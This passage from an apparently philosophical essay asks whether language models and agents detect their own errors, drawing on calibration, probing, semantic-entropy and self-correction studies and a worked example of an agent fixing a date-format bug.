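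Another objection is that detecting an error already requires content. Two dials that both read 60 don't confirm each other if one shows speed and the other temperature, so comparing them seems to depend on what each one represents. Bielecka and Miłkowski's earlier chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, answers that checking for coherence is purely computational and doesn't presuppose content. The controller, for example, only needs wires from both speed indicators to a part that subtracts one reading from the other.

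That removes the circularity, but subtraction can't make the readings about speed. The chapter relies on biological functions for that, as other versions of teleosemantics do. Error detection shows that a state's truth or falsity can affect what the system does. Requiring it therefore adds to a theory of functions but can't replace one.

A system can also pass every check because its falsehoods are consistent with each other. A traveller whose watch and phone are both set to the wrong time zone will find that they agree. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?", 2020), a commentary on an earlier book by Bielecka, discusses counterexamples to the idea that coherence leads to truth and argues that they are only apparent. It also argues that seeking coherence remains the basis of good "epistemic hygiene". A more modest reply is that the demand requires a system to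 be able to detect only some of its errors, and the traveller could still check a station clock.

### Error signals that the model may not use

Language models contain a lot of information about their own errors, but it is often a researcher who extracts it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether the confidence of Anthropic's models at the time was *calibrated*. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models estimate the probability that an answer they had just given was true, and trained them to predict whether they could answer a question. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of questions.

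A model can be well calibrated and still unable to detect its errors. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 60 per cent, and 600 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 400 mistakes. Another model gives 500 answers a probability of 95 per cent, and 475 are right. It gives the other 500 a probability of 25 per cent, and 125 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but withholding the second group would remove 375 of its 400 mistakes, along with 125 right answers.

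In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. The probes worked best on the tokens containing the answer, but often failed on kinds of tasks they had not been trained on, which suggests that there is no single signal for truth. When the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them, it sometimes picked a correct answer that the model rarely gave. In those cases, the activations carried information that would have improved the model's answer, but the model did not use it effectively.

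It is also possible to look for errors without examining activations. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked the same question several times and grouped answers with the same meaning. If *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c).

Ten different birthdays in ten attempts would give an uncertainty of about 3.3 bits, while nine identical answers and one different one would give about 0.47. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a measure that ignored meaning. The method is designed to detect arbitrary errors, so it, too, misses falsehoods that a model repeats every time. If a model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in all ten answers, for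 example, the uncertainty is zero.

In both studies, something outside the model made the comparison, a probe in one and a program that grouped the answers in the other. By contrast, the model itself uses the known-name signal when it answers or declines. Researchers could apply Harding's test for use to other error signals by changing the activations so that a probe reads "wrong" instead of "right", then checking whether the model withdraws its answer or starts to check it. If a company added a program that withholds answers when the uncertainty is high, the model and program together would respond to a sign of error, even though the model alone does not.

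### Correcting an answer without outside help

Early attempts to have language models correct themselves often made their answers less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without saying whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89.0 per cent after two.

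*Reasoning models* write out long solutions before they answer, and developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers. In its 2025 report on the R1 models, DeepSeek says that one of them began to stop and reconsider earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. Rechecking persisted because it led to correct answers, so such training can give it a function.

But much of the rechecking seems to have little effect. *First Try Matters* (Kang et al., 2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that their reflections after the first answer rarely changed it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether an answer reached partway through a solution was correct. Using the probe to decide when to stop reduced the text the models produced by 24 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The models evidently had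 information about whether they were right, but often kept checking anyway.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested models without this kind of training by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models often failed to correct mistakes in their own text that they could correct in the user's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89 per cent. The models apparently could correct the mistakes, but their own wrong answers didn't trigger the correction. All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check themselves better.

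### A classifier, a single answer and an agent

Whether a network meets the demand depends on how we read it. We can compare an image classifier with fixed weights, a language model that answers once, and an *agent*, meaning a language model connected to tools, that runs code and revises it when it fails:

| What the demand requires | Classifier | Language model answering once | Agent that runs code |
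|---|---|---|---|
| Some sign of error changes what the system does | No | Sometimes, if it declines to answer or revises a step | Yes |
| An action fails to have the expected result, and the system registers this (Bickhard) | No | No, because it gets no result back | Yes, if the code crashes or fails a test |
| The system compares independent sources and responds to their accuracy (Bielecka and Miłkowski) | No | Only if it reaches the answer in two independent ways | Yes, if the test doesn't share the mistaken assumption |

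Training the classifier involved measuring its errors, but Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that many trained networks have nothing that detects discrepancies when they are in use. Bickhard reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks trained networks only sort inputs into classes, which can help a system set up representations but is not itself representation.

Suppose someone asks an agent to calculate average delivery times from a file with dates such as 03/04/2026. The agent writes a program that assumes the day comes first. When the program reaches 04/13/2026, it stops with an error because there is no month 13. The agent then changes the order and runs the program again. If every day in the file had been 12 or lower, the program would have finished and given a wrong average without reporting an error. A test that the agent wrote under the same assumption would also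 have passed.

Bielecka and Miłkowski argue for attributing a false representation in cases like this. In their example, Alice waits for a bus, unaware that the company has cancelled it. Her waiting makes sense if she falsely believes the bus is coming, but without that belief we might have to call her irrational. Similarly, the agent's first program makes sense if the agent took the day to come first. But this argument works only if we first assume that the agent is rational, which an anti-representationalist need not accept for a language model. Bielecka and Miłkowski themselves deny that machine learning automatically produces states with content.

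An anti-representationalist can easily describe some revisions as control by feedback. A short program that tries one date format after another until nothing crashes works much like the Watt governor, and we don't need to say that it believed anything about dates. The agent is harder to describe this way if, after the same error message, it also corrects the month labels on a chart and a total it calculated earlier. Neither had caused a crash, so the feedback didn't identify them, but both depended on the assumption that the day comes first.

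Hutto and Myin could also reply that the agent does much of its work in public symbols, which on their view can be true or false. If the agent wrote in its notes that the day comes first, it could find and correct that sentence, and everything that depends on it, without any of its activations having been false. So the fact that it successfully revised the program doesn't show that it had a false internal state.

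Researchers could look for such a state by giving the agent the file without letting it write notes, and searching for activations that carry the order of day and month while it writes the program. They could then change these activations to values typical of month-first dates, with no error message, and see whether the program, the chart and the total all change together. If all three did, the case for content would be as strong as for a farm network that used one state for several tasks, but an anti-representationalist could still say that the state had a target and no content.
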